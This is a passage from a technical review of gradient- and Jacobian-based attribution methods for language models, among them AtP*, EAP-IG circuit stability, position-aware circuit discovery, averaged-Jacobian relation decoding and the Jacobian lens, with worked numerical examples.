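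$$z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\sum_{i,k} f_i\, g_k\,(W_Q u_i)\cdot(W_K w_k)\; +\; \text{terms for the constants and the reconstruction error}.$$

Each term corresponds to one query-side feature and one key-side feature, and the terms add up to the attention score. Sorting them by size shows which feature pairs raised the head's score for that position and which lowered it.

A researcher also has to know which heads to examine. For each edge in the graph, the method calculates how much each head contributed, using the value path with frozen attention. This calculation is impractical for features several layers apart because too many chains of heads connect them, so Kamath and colleagues place features at every layer. An edge can then involve several heads in the same layer, but not chains of heads across layers. But their edges also have to pass through real MLPs, which are nonlinear,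 so the attributions may hold only for the prompt at hand.

In their most instructive case, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a yes-or-no question about whether the colour of a banana is yellow. The model answered "Yes", and with "red" in place of "yellow" it answered "No". The researchers expected it to work out a banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of that. In the "yellow" version, features on the word "banana" fed a feature for plausible properties of things. In the "red" version, broadly similar features on the same word fed one for discordant statements, so the features on "banana" didn't explain the difference.

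Different sets of heads carried the edge in the "yellow" and "red" versions. In the "yellow" set, a yellow feature on the query side raised the attention score when paired with banana features on the key side, and a red feature lowered it. In the "red" set, the signs were reversed. The researchers tested this by weakening a yellow feature and adding a red one only in the query-side input to these heads. The "yellow" set stopped attending to "banana", the "red" set started, and the answer flipped to "No". Some of the same heads also seem to check arithmetic, attending differently to the second number in 18+5=23 and 18+6=23.

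The method also supplies the explanation missing from the "Aunt Sally" graph. The heads that copy "Sally" attend to it partly because features for the name of an aunt or uncle are active at both positions. When the researchers removed these features from the key side of the relevant heads (between 3% and 10% of all heads), the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

These attributions explain individual scores, but the attention pattern depends on the differences between scores. In the two-position head, scores of (5, 3) give the same weights as (2, 0). A pair of features that adds 3 to both scores could therefore rank first in the attribution for the first position without changing the attention pattern. The method gives the scores at every position, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out the inhibitory effects that matter and have to look for them by hand. The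 features also don't capture the rotation that many models apply to queries and keys based on their position in the sequence, even though it affects the scores. In the multiple-choice example, reconstruction errors hid how the features for a correct answer arose.

Many pairs and many heads usually contribute to one edge, so the explanations can also be long. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) shortens them by training GPT-2 further until most of its attention connections have no effect. Explaining 90% of the attribution between features then took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. In one example, five heads were enough, while the original model needed more than forty. But these explanations describe the retrained model, which may not attend the way the original does.

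### AtP\* and its successors

Attribution patching has the opposite problem. It includes the pattern path but approximates it badly when the softmax is saturated. In 2024 *AtP* introduced a corrected version, called AtP\*, which recomputes the softmax. When a query or key changes, the method calculates the head's new attention weights $a'_j$ exactly and uses a gradient only for the rest of the model:

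$$\hat\Delta = \sum_j (a'_j - a_j)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_j}.$$

In the two-position head, lowering the first score from 8 to 0 changes the first weight from 0.9997 to 0.5. The corrected estimate of this change is −0.4997, which is exact, whereas the plain derivative gave −0.003. Applying the correction to all the queries and keys in a model takes less computation than two forward passes.

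AtP\* also deals with cancellation between a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers. It repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer to zero, and averages the absolute values of the estimates with a small rescaling. In the earlier example, a direct effect of 1.00 nearly cancelled against an indirect one, leaving an estimated total of only 0.0025. If the whole indirect effect runs through one layer, zeroing the gradient there gives an estimate of 1.00. In a 36-layer model the average is then about 0.03, large enough to notice. Taking absolute values removes the sign, so the result is useful for ranking components but doesn't measure their effects.

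The cancellation tends to occur on particular prompt pairs, so dropping gradients helps less when a researcher averages over many pairs. *AtP* therefore recommends the full method for a single pair. For many pairs, it recommends only the softmax correction for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

Newer work mostly uses other corrections. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of how consistent circuits are, scores components with integrated gradients and with relevance patching. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching, which keeps the attribution patching formula but freezes the normalization divisors and the nonlinear factors of the activation functions when computing the gradient. *RelP* also lists a rule for freezing attention, but its experiments didn't use it.

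On 100 prompts of the task with two names, this brought the estimates much closer to activation patching. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. For the residual stream in GPT-2 Small, it rose from 0.753 to 0.968. The gains for attention outputs were mostly small, and in GPT-2 Small the correlation fell slightly, from 0.979 to 0.962. For the residual stream in Qwen2-7B, the largest model, the correlation rose from 0.230 to 0.549, which is still a loose fit.

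A frozen derivative predicts interventions better than the true one, probably because patching makes large changes. SiLU is flat at $z = -1.28$, where its output is −0.28, so the true derivative there predicts no change in output when $z$ moves to 0. The frozen factor is 0.22, the slope of the line from that point to the origin, and it predicts the real change of 0.28. A patch rarely takes a neuron to exactly zero, but the slope of a line between two distant points is often a better guide to a large step than the slope at one point.

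In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) keep the pattern path but change its gradient. In their example, a head has weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions with values 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two scores leaves the output at 1, because the softmax moves the weight to the other position, but removing both changes the output. At both positions $v_s - o$ is zero, so the gradient with respect to either score is zero even though the two scores together determine the output. Edin and colleagues found near-redundancy of this kind in every input they tested.

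GIM recomputes the softmax in the backward pass with a temperature of 2, which spreads the weights more evenly and brings in positions with different values. It also freezes normalization and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, because the plain gradient counts such products twice. For example, if both factors of 2 × 3 grow in proportion, multiplying each factor by the product's derivative with respect to it and adding the results gives 12, not 6.

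GIM averaged 2.13 on a circuit-finding benchmark, against 1.56 for the better version of integrated gradients and 0.93 for plain gradients. On a second metric, which ignores the signs of the scores, GIM and integrated gradients did about the same. The new softmax gradient may not be the main reason for GIM's success. When Edin and colleagues used GIM to find the important words in reading-comprehension questions for Llama 3.2 1B, it scored 0.69. The score fell to 0.36 without frozen normalization and to 0.45 without the halving, but only to 0.68 without the softmax change. The softmax change mattered more for one of the Qwen models.

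Zhang and Wang found that GIM estimated the effect of one head at a time less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On the two-name task in GPT-2, the error was 18% for plain attribution patching and 55% for GIM. GIM estimates what happens when several scores change together, which is a different experiment from patching one head, so these results don't contradict each other.

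Zhang and Wang's own method adds the curvature that a first-order estimate ignores:

$$\hat\Delta_2 = \nabla_a M\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the patched activation. For $M(a) = a^2$ with $a = 1$ and $\delta = 1$, the extra term is 1, which raises the estimate from 2 to the correct 3. The method needs only one more backward pass because it never computes $H$ in full, only its product with $\delta$. For large patches, it splits the change into several steps. With five steps, the error on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 20% to 4% on the two-name task, but only from 53% to 49% on factual completion.

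Zhang and Wang also argue that local fixes such as AtP\* can't be complete, because most of the error arises further downstream. The argument is plausible, since AtP\* still uses a plain gradient after the softmax. However, they left AtP\* out of their comparison because it works on smaller components.

The latest of these methods, from Zhang and colleagues, corrects many estimates using a few exact measurements. A component's error is consistent across prompts of the same task, so the corrections can be learned from earlier prompts, though they may not carry over to another task.

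### When to freeze attention

The case for freezing normalization and activation functions is fairly strong, because freezing them makes estimates agree better with real interventions. No comparable result supports freezing attention patterns. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't freeze them, and Edin and colleagues object that freezing them discards "potentially crucial information". Do and Thai's measurements support this objection, since some small changes shrank when attention weights were fixed and grew when the weights could vary.

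Frozen attention works best for finding what the heads copied, as with the acronym. It fails when the change under study would alter where a head attends. Replacing "yellow" with "red" changes the answer about the banana largely by changing which heads attend to it, and a derivative taken with the "yellow" patterns would leave out that effect. To check which case applies, a researcher can run the intervention twice, once with the attention patterns free to change and once with them held at their original values. If the results are close, freezing attention leaves out little of the intervention's effect.

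Freezing attention patterns can also exaggerate an effect. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the features that made heads attend to "Sally", they needed fewer than half as many heads to get the same result if they froze the other heads' patterns. They suspect that the other heads otherwise compensate by attending to "Sally" themselves. Freezing prevents this, so it can make a few heads look more important than they are when the model runs normally.

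Nor does freezing make an attribution independent of context, because the frozen weights come from the prompt.

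## How much attributions vary across prompts and positions

The best measurements of how much attributions depend on the prompt come from circuit discovery, the search for a small set of connections that accounts for a model's behaviour on one task. Researchers usually score every connection on many prompts, average the scores and keep the connections with the highest averages. If the scores depend mostly on the model rather than the prompt, different prompts for the same task should give roughly the same circuit.

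### How EAP-IG finds a circuit

The standard method is EAP-IG, short for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in 2024. An edge runs from the output of one component, $u$, to the input of a later component, $v$. The method takes a prompt $x$ and a corrupted version $x'$, and estimates what would happen if $v$ received the output that $u$ has on the corrupted prompt. It uses the attribution patching formula, but averages the gradient over $K$ points on the straight line between the two prompts' embeddings:

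$$S(u\to v) = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\nabla_v M(x^k), \qquad x^k = x + \tfrac{k}{K}(x'-x).$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on the two prompts, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient with respect to $v$'s input. With $K = 1$ this is plain edge attribution patching (EAP). The method averages the scores over a dataset, keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores, and removes any that no longer connect to the rest. To test the circuit, researchers hold all other edges at their corrupted values and check whether the model still gives its original answers.

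### Variation between prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patched every edge in GPT-2 Small separately on each prompt of the greater-than task, where the model has to complete a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect. Approximation error can't explain this variation, because patching measures each effect directly instead of estimating it from gradients.

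The standard deviation of the EAP estimates often exceeded their mean. Méloux and colleagues attribute the increase in relative variation to noise from the approximation. However, the EAP scores generally had smaller standard deviations than the real effects. The ratio of standard deviation to mean rose because the means were smaller by an even larger factor.

Averaging removes much of this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 1,000 prompts is uncertain by only about 3%. But the method then keeps only the edges above a cutoff, and a small error can move an edge across it. Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on many versions of each dataset and compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index. This is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of 20 edges each that share 15 have an index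 of 15/25, or 0.6. The averages below cover GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B.

| Change to the dataset | Mean overlap | Edges in common, if circuits are equal in size |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts with replacement | 0.561 | 72% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 88% |
| Rephrased prompts | 0.799 | 89% |

Sampling noise alone doesn't explain why resampling changed the circuits most, because a new dataset of the same size should contain about as much noise as a resampled one. The figure for rephrasing excludes subject-verb agreement, one of the three tasks, because its prompts were too simple to rephrase. Circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 Small, and instruction tuning made little difference.

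The method's settings could matter even more than the data. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, two variants of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of prompts. Quite different circuits can fit the same behaviour, so a low overlap doesn't prove that the model computes its answer differently. Overlap is also a coarse measure for the smaller circuits, since replacing one edge in a circuit of seven lowers it to 0.75. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the overlap from at least 100 resamplings, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

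Part of the instability comes from how EAP-IG weights its gradients. It moves the input in equal steps, but an internal activation may make most of its change in one of them. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, replace the equal weights with the activation's actual change in each step. If $a^k$ is the activation at step $k$ and $g^k$ is the gradient there, the two scores are

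$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k, \qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1}-a^k).$$

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays there, while the gradient is 1 in the first step and 3 in the second. EAP-IG gives a score of 2. CEAP gives 1 because the activation didn't change while the gradient was 3. Wu and colleagues also prove that when a function is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches in the same order as activation patching, while EAP-IG may rank them differently. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000. In GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the CEAP circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as the EAP-IG circuits did.

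### Changes of wording

Better scoring didn't remove the effect of wording. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts for each task, written in several templates, and identified a circuit for each prompt separately. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the other two tasks and in Pythia-160M.

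This seems to contradict the overlap of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found for rephrased prompts, but they averaged the scores over a whole dataset before choosing each circuit, which can hide differences between individual prompts. They also didn't rephrase the subject-verb prompts, where Wu and colleagues found their clearest split.

An average over both groups of templates would mix two sets of edges that the model may never use together. The mixture could also mislead anyone trying to change the model's behaviour. In one case, Wu and colleagues used a circuit from one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another, and the model moved towards singular verbs instead. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the number of templates is unlimited. That claim goes well beyond the evidence, which comes from small models and short, artificial prompts,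 but the evidence is good enough to doubt that a circuit found on one template will hold for another.

Circuits from different templates overlapped more in models trained to have fewer nonzero weights, which could mean that sparsity forces a model to use one circuit for all templates. But circuits for different tasks also overlapped more, to a similar extent, so these models may be reusing the same few components for everything.

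Some of the reported variation between prompts is an artefact of the measure. A common test of a circuit is its unfaithfulness,

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|,$$

where $Q$ is how much the output changes between the corrupted and the original prompt. If the model's output changes by 0.80 and the circuit's by 0.60, $U$ is 0.25. If they change by 0.01 and 0.21, the gap is still 0.20 but $U$ is 20. Wu and colleagues found that extreme values usually came from prompts like the latter, on which the full model barely responded. On one such prompt, $U$ was 0.267 with 31 edges and rose to around 80 with a larger circuit.

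### Credit that stays the same on every prompt

A component can also score high on every prompt without doing anything specific to the task. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) show this in *Every Component Is a Lookup* with a method that uses no gradients. The method holds the attention weights and neuron activations at their values on the prompt and passes credit for the predicted token backwards through the model. At each attention head, it divides the credit among the positions the head read from, according to how much each contributed to the head's output. It then splits each position's share equally between the query, the key and the value, and divides each third among the earlier components that produced that vector. The equal split is a convention, since the method doesn't measure how much each of the three matters.

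Chen and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 Small on 100 prompts of the two-name task and 100 matched control prompts in which no name repeats. The table shows how much credit some earlier heads received for their input to the heads that suppress the repeated name. Coverage is the percentage of runs in which a head appeared among those sources.

| Head | Credit, name repeats | Credit, no repeat | Coverage, name repeats | Coverage, no repeat |
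|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, head 0 | 4.39% | 0.21% | 96.5% | 55.5% |
| Layer 5, head 5 | 3.01% | 0.25% | 95.0% | 57.2% |
| Layer 1, head 8 | 6.15% | 7.71% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Layer 0, head 1 | 10.82% | 14.65% | 100% | 100% |

On the task prompts alone, the layer-0 head looks more than twice as important as the layer-3 head. Only the control prompts show that the layer-3 head responds to the repeated name, while the layer-0 head receives its attribution whether or not the name is repeated. Chen and colleagues compare the layer-0 heads to a bias term, a constant that a model adds regardless of the input. Some layer-1 heads behaved the same way, so leaving out layer 0 would not remove all the constant attribution.

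A head with constant credit may still be relevant to the task. The published circuit for the two-name task includes two layer-0 heads as detectors of repeated names, and both had full coverage on the control prompts. The comparison also requires a prompt that removes the task and changes little else, and Chen and colleagues had none for the greater-than task.

Attribution patching includes this kind of comparison, since an activation that is the same on both prompts gets a score of zero. However, the result depends on the second prompt. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings, the circuit they found in GPT-2 Small changed with the amount of noise.

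### Adding up scores over positions

Automatic methods commonly add up an edge's scores over all token positions, which assumes that the edge has the same role at each one. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that this can hide an important edge in two ways. Scores with opposite signs cancel, so an edge that scores 100 at one position and −95 at another totals only 5. Small scores also accumulate, so an edge that scores 15 at each of ten positions totals 150 and outranks an edge that scores 100 at the only position where it matters.

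Both errors are common in practice. Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 Small on the two-name task, once with signed scores summed over positions and once with absolute scores, which cannot cancel. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%, while lists from different subsets of the prompts differed by only 3.9%. To measure accumulation, they compared the sum of an edge's absolute scores with its largest score at any position. Those lists differed by 17.5%, against 3.6% for different subsets. On this task, the treatment of positions changed the ranking over four times as much as the choice of prompts did.

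Their alternative scores each edge separately at each position. For an attention head at position $t$, it gives separate scores to the value and the key at every position the head can read, and to the query at $t$. To score one of these vectors, the method replaces it with its counterpart from the corrupted prompt and recomputes the head's output exactly, including the softmax. If the output changes from $z_t$ to $z^*_t$, the estimate is

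$$\hat\Delta = (z^*_t - z_t)\cdot\nabla_{z_t}M.$$

As in AtP\*, the gradient covers only the part of the model after the head.

On the greater-than task, the position-aware circuits were about as faithful as position-blind ones but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction arises because a position-blind circuit has to include an edge at every position or at none.

Prompts of different lengths are harder to handle because the fifth token may be a name in one sentence and a verb in the next. Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet divide the prompts into spans with the same role, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. For the greater-than task, Claude first put all four digits of the starting year into one span. When it also received gradient-based scores showing which tokens mattered, it separated the last two digits, which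 the answer depends on, and small circuits became more faithful. The method still sums scores within each span, so some cancellation can remain, and it requires the spans to come in the same order in every prompt.

### Choosing an output direction

Even on a single prompt, the ranking of input tokens depends on which property of the output the researcher wants to explain. Jacobian Scopes scores input tokens by their effect along one output direction. To trace the word "liberal" to "Columbia", it used the output matrix's row for "liberal" as that direction. Liu and colleagues also propose two directions that don't require a target token.

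Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to the final vector most alters the whole distribution over next tokens. If $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, this direction is the leading eigenvector of

$$F = W_U^{\top}\big(\text{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big)W_U.$$

This is useful when a prompt has many reasonable continuations. When Llama 3.2 3B translated a line of Dante, it spread its prediction over several English phrasings, so a gradient for any one word would have covered only one phrasing.

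Temperature Scope uses the direction of the final vector. Lengthening that vector multiplies every logit by the same factor, which makes the model more confident without changing how it ranks the tokens. The score therefore measures how much each input token affects the model's confidence. When Llama 3.2 continued a chaotic series of numbers, the highest scores went to earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one.

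Liu and colleagues tested the rankings by setting the embeddings of the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens to zero and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct token fell. In Qwen2.5 3B, on passages whose last word depends on distant context, the average fall was 1.55 for Temperature Scope, 1.41 for Fisher Scope and 1.34 for the single-token version, against 0.29 for randomly chosen tokens. On translation in Gemma 3 4B, Temperature Scope produced the smallest fall of the three, 0.99, and integrated gradients produced a larger fall than any of them, 1.34.

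Across six models and two datasets, the best of three Scopes significantly beat the best of two older methods in 10 of 12 comparisons. Having more Scopes to choose from favours them slightly, but most of the differences were too clear for this to explain. The best direction varied with the model and the task.

The earliest tokens tend to score high whatever they contain. This happened when Llama 3.2 continued a random walk, where old values carry little information about the next one. Liu and colleagues attribute the high scores to attention sinks, tokens at the start of a sequence on which heads put their spare attention weight. The value path may explain how, because its derivative is proportional to the attention weight and doesn't depend on the size of the value vector. A token with a small value vector can therefore have a large derivative even if the head copies almost nothing from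 it.

Chen and colleagues measured a similar distortion in their own method. The first position ranked highest on 32% of two-name prompts when they split a head's credit among positions according to attention weight alone, but on none when they split it according to what each position contributed to the head's output. A high gradient at the first token is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that token's content.

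### Attribution through generated tokens

When a model writes out its reasoning, each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next. Attributing the final answer directly to the prompt treats the tokens in between as fixed. The gradient includes the prompt's effect on the internal vectors at those positions, but not its effect on which tokens the model generated. If a model adds two numbers from the prompt, writes down the sum and then uses only the sum, the original numbers may receive almost no attribution for the answer.

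Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, recover this indirect influence with a graph whose nodes are tokens, unlike the feature graphs of Ameisen and colleagues. They attribute each generated token to all the tokens before it, discard negative scores, and scale the rest to add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these weights, the total influence along all paths is

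$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I-A)^{-1}.$$

Suppose a model's intermediate step gets 0.9 of its credit from prompt sentence P and 0.1 from prompt sentence Q, and the answer gets 0.8 of its credit from the intermediate step and 0.2 directly from Q. If we count only the credit that goes directly from the prompt to the answer, Q gets all of it. If we also count the credit that passes through the intermediate step, P gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and Q gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

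Walker and Ewetz work with whole sentences to save computation. They tested the graph on arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, and measured the proportion of relevant sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. With scores from deleting sentences, the graph raised this proportion from 0.26 to 0.44 in Llama 3 8B and from 0.19 to 0.44 in Qwen 3 4B. The graph helped less with integrated gradients, raising the proportion from 0.55 to 0.64 in Llama 3 3B but lowering it slightly in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B.

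They also deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original output became less likely. The graph gave better rankings in every one of these tests, although the improvement was sometimes tiny.

Scaling the weights to sum to 1 assigns all the credit to the prompt, even the full share for a stock phrase that the model would have written after almost any prompt. Discarding negative scores also hides sentences that made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz tried relaxing both rules, but the attributions became substantially less faithful.

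### Jacobian energy

The methods above mostly explain one chosen output. Yan and colleagues instead measured how strongly every position affects every later one. They define the Jacobian energy of a source position $t$ and a target position $t'$ as

$$E_\ell(t,t') = \left\lVert\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right\rVert^2.$$

With the Frobenius norm, this is the sum of the squares of the Jacobian's entries. It measures the overall strength of the response to small changes at the source, regardless of their direction.

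In Qwen3-8B, the total energy was highest for early layers and decayed with depth, as fewer blocks remained to act on a change. A small fraction of the position pairs held most of the energy, and this concentration increased with depth.

Some of that concentration follows from the architecture. At the last layer, the source and target vectors are the same, so the Jacobian is the identity matrix when $t = t'$ and zero for every other pair. In a sequence of 100 tokens, all the energy is therefore in 100 of the 5,050 possible pairs. Layers near the output come close to this limit.

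Yan and colleagues plotted the 400 strongest pairs in each layer, about 13% of the total. Many lay on or near the diagonal, where the target is the source position itself or one close to it. This pattern was strongest in later layers, where little computation remains before the model predicts the next token. Other strong pairs formed straight lines across the plot, because some source positions influenced many later positions and some target positions were influenced by many earlier ones.

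They associate these lines with concepts when the positions are stable across prompts and hold interpretable tokens. But an attention sink could produce the same kind of line, since many later positions attend to it, so a line alone doesn't show that a position holds a concept. Either way, the Jacobians at these positions are so much larger than the rest that they account for most of an average over all position pairs.

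## Averaging Jacobians over many contexts

Because a Jacobian computed on one prompt may be specific to that prompt, researchers can average Jacobians over many prompts. They hope that effects peculiar to one prompt will partly cancel, while effects common to all of them remain. The generality of the result depends on which prompts they include.

### Averages for one relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, used averaged Jacobians to study how models recall facts. To continue "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", a model has to get from a subject, Miles Davis, to an object, the trumpet, by way of a relation, the instrument a musician plays. Let $s$ be the residual vector at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and let $F(s)$ be the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the object. Hernandez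 and colleagues asked whether a single matrix and a constant could stand in for $F$ for every musician. They took eight examples of a relation, computed the Jacobian $J_i$ of $F$ at each subject $s_i$, and averaged:

$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i}\big(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big), \qquad F(s) \approx \beta W s + b.$$

The factor $\beta$ corrects the averaged Jacobian, which understates how much the output changes from one subject to the next. Hernandez and colleagues attributed this to normalization and multiplied the Jacobian by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* that without such a factor, the part that all subjects share dominates, and the map returns much the same object for every subject.

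Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, covering facts, common sense, word forms and social biases. Their main score, faithfulness, is the share of new subjects for which the map's top token matches the model's. It exceeded 60% for almost half the relations. The logit lens and a linear regression fitted to the same number of examples both did worse. The score is somewhat generous because it counts only the object's first token and because they chose the layer separately for each relation.

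A second score, causality, measures how well the inverted map can be used to edit the model's answers. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, the experimenter subtracts Davis's final-layer vector from a guitarist's and multiplies the difference by an approximate inverse of $W$. The experimenter then adds the result to the subject's vector, and the edit succeeds if the model answers "guitar". For almost all relations, causality was higher than faithfulness.

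Linear methods failed almost completely on some relations. For example, none scored above 6% on the chief executives of companies, although GPT-J correctly named 69 of them when asked.

The maps could also recover facts that the prompt had suppressed. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo", and had it complete the sentence a third time. Across 11,891 such prompts, the model ranked the true answer first 2% of the time, while the averaged map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked it first 54% of the time. A Jacobian taken on the misleading prompt alone would have described how the model arrives at "Oslo".

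Later work confirms that the method works much better for some relations than for others. In the open model OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 87.5% for the capitals of countries and 7.5% for people's fathers. Some of the high scores are weak evidence that the method works. For the university a person attended, the model's answer began with the token "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could match that token without identifying the university.

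Rohweder and colleagues also found that they could predict faithfulness without using the relation. They averaged Jacobians over other entities of the same type, such as other countries, in the neutral prompt "{} is known for", and checked how highly the result ranked the model's answer. Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. They conclude that linear decodability depends mostly on what the subject's vector already contains. But for fathers, mothers and chief executives, where nearly every subject has a different answer, faithfulness was 26 to 38 percentage points below the prediction, so the relation matters too.

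An average of this kind applies across subjects, but only for one relation. The matrix for instruments doesn't work for birthplaces, so a researcher has to know which relation matters in a prompt to choose the right matrix.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, removes this restriction by averaging over ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the work in which they replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside a Claude model. They argue that a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a concept with the particular use of that concept in the context. To isolate the general disposition, they compute for each layer $\ell$

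$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The expectation is over source positions $t$, target positions $t' \geq t$, and 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text resembling the model's pretraining data. It includes later targets because a representation may affect a word that the model writes many tokens afterwards. Each sequence has 8,256 such pairs of positions, so the matrix for each layer is the average of about eight million Jacobians.

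The Jacobians for each pair of source and target positions don't have to be computed separately. After the model runs on a sequence, a backward pass starts with a 1 in entry $i$ of the final vector at every position and zeros elsewhere. Because derivatives add, the result at each source position is the derivative of entry $i$ summed over all target positions, where targets before the source contribute nothing. The mean over source positions is row $i$ of that sequence's matrix, and the same pass gives this row for every layer. Repeating this for each entry fills the matrices, which are then averaged over the sequences.

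The largest GPT-2 would need 1.6 million passes for the full corpus at one pass per entry, though software can batch them. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* documents a lens for a model whose activation vectors have 6,144 entries. Computing 64 rows at a time required 96 batched passes per prompt. A machine with eight H200 processors took about 526 seconds per prompt, and two such machines ran for 18.6 hours each to process all 250 prompts. Once the lens is computed, reading an activation requires only a matrix multiplication.

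The procedure sums over targets, whereas the formula takes a mean. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, put the sum in the formula itself. If every pair of positions counts equally and all sequences are 128 tokens long, the sum and the mean differ only by a factor of 64.5, which cancels in the final normalization. Averaging over each source's targets first would instead weight the pairs unequally. The last position has only itself as a target, so that one pair would weigh as much as all 128 pairs that start at the first position combined.

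Gurnee and colleagues are also inconsistent about the target layer. Their main text names the final layer, but their appendix gives the penultimate one as the default for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because including the last block sometimes added noise to the readouts. Details like this are easy to get wrong without noticing. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports four failed attempts to reproduce the conventions, which include using "layer $\ell$" to mean the vector leaving block $\ell$. Every wrong version gave plausible numbers, and only a comparison with a published lens revealed the errors.

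### Reading an activation

To read a middle-layer vector $h$, the lens multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then applies the model's own final steps:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big).$$

The result ranks the vocabulary by how strongly a vector like $h$ tends, on average over contexts, to make the model output each token now or later. The explainer *J-Space* (2026) gives an example from a 34-layer Gemma 3 model with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, and words such as "legs" and "claws" rose in layer 25. The logit lens didn't show "spider" and "legs" until after layer 26.

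Each vocabulary token $w$ has its own direction in this readout, the J-lens vector $v_w$. If $u_w$ is the token's row of the output matrix, written as a column, then

$$v_w = J_\ell^{\top}u_w.$$

Gurnee and colleagues define the vectors $v_w$ as the rows of $W_U J_\ell$, so the dot product $v_w\cdot h$ is the token's score before normalization. To reproduce the lens's ranking exactly, one must first multiply $u_w$ by the learned scale of the final normalization. Murphy and Brostow do this, as does *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026). The rest of the normalization divides every token's score by the same number, which leaves the order unchanged.

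Each of the lens's vectors comes from a single token, so the lens has no vector for a word that spans several tokens. While Claude processed a scenario about blackmail, the closest lens reading was the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues offer the template lens as a substitute. They have Claude write passages that lead up to a given word, average the activations just before the word would appear, subtract the mean for all other words, and correct for correlations between entries. This gives a usable vector for "blackmail", but it comes from correlations in the activations, not from derivatives.

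### Steering, ablation and swaps

J-lens vectors can also be used to change an activation $h$. Steering, the simplest intervention, adds a multiple of the vector, giving $h + \alpha v_w$. Ablation removes the concept, either with a negative $\alpha$ or by subtracting the whole component of $h$ along $v_w$. The third intervention swaps two concepts, as in the earlier example that replaced García Márquez with Victor Hugo.

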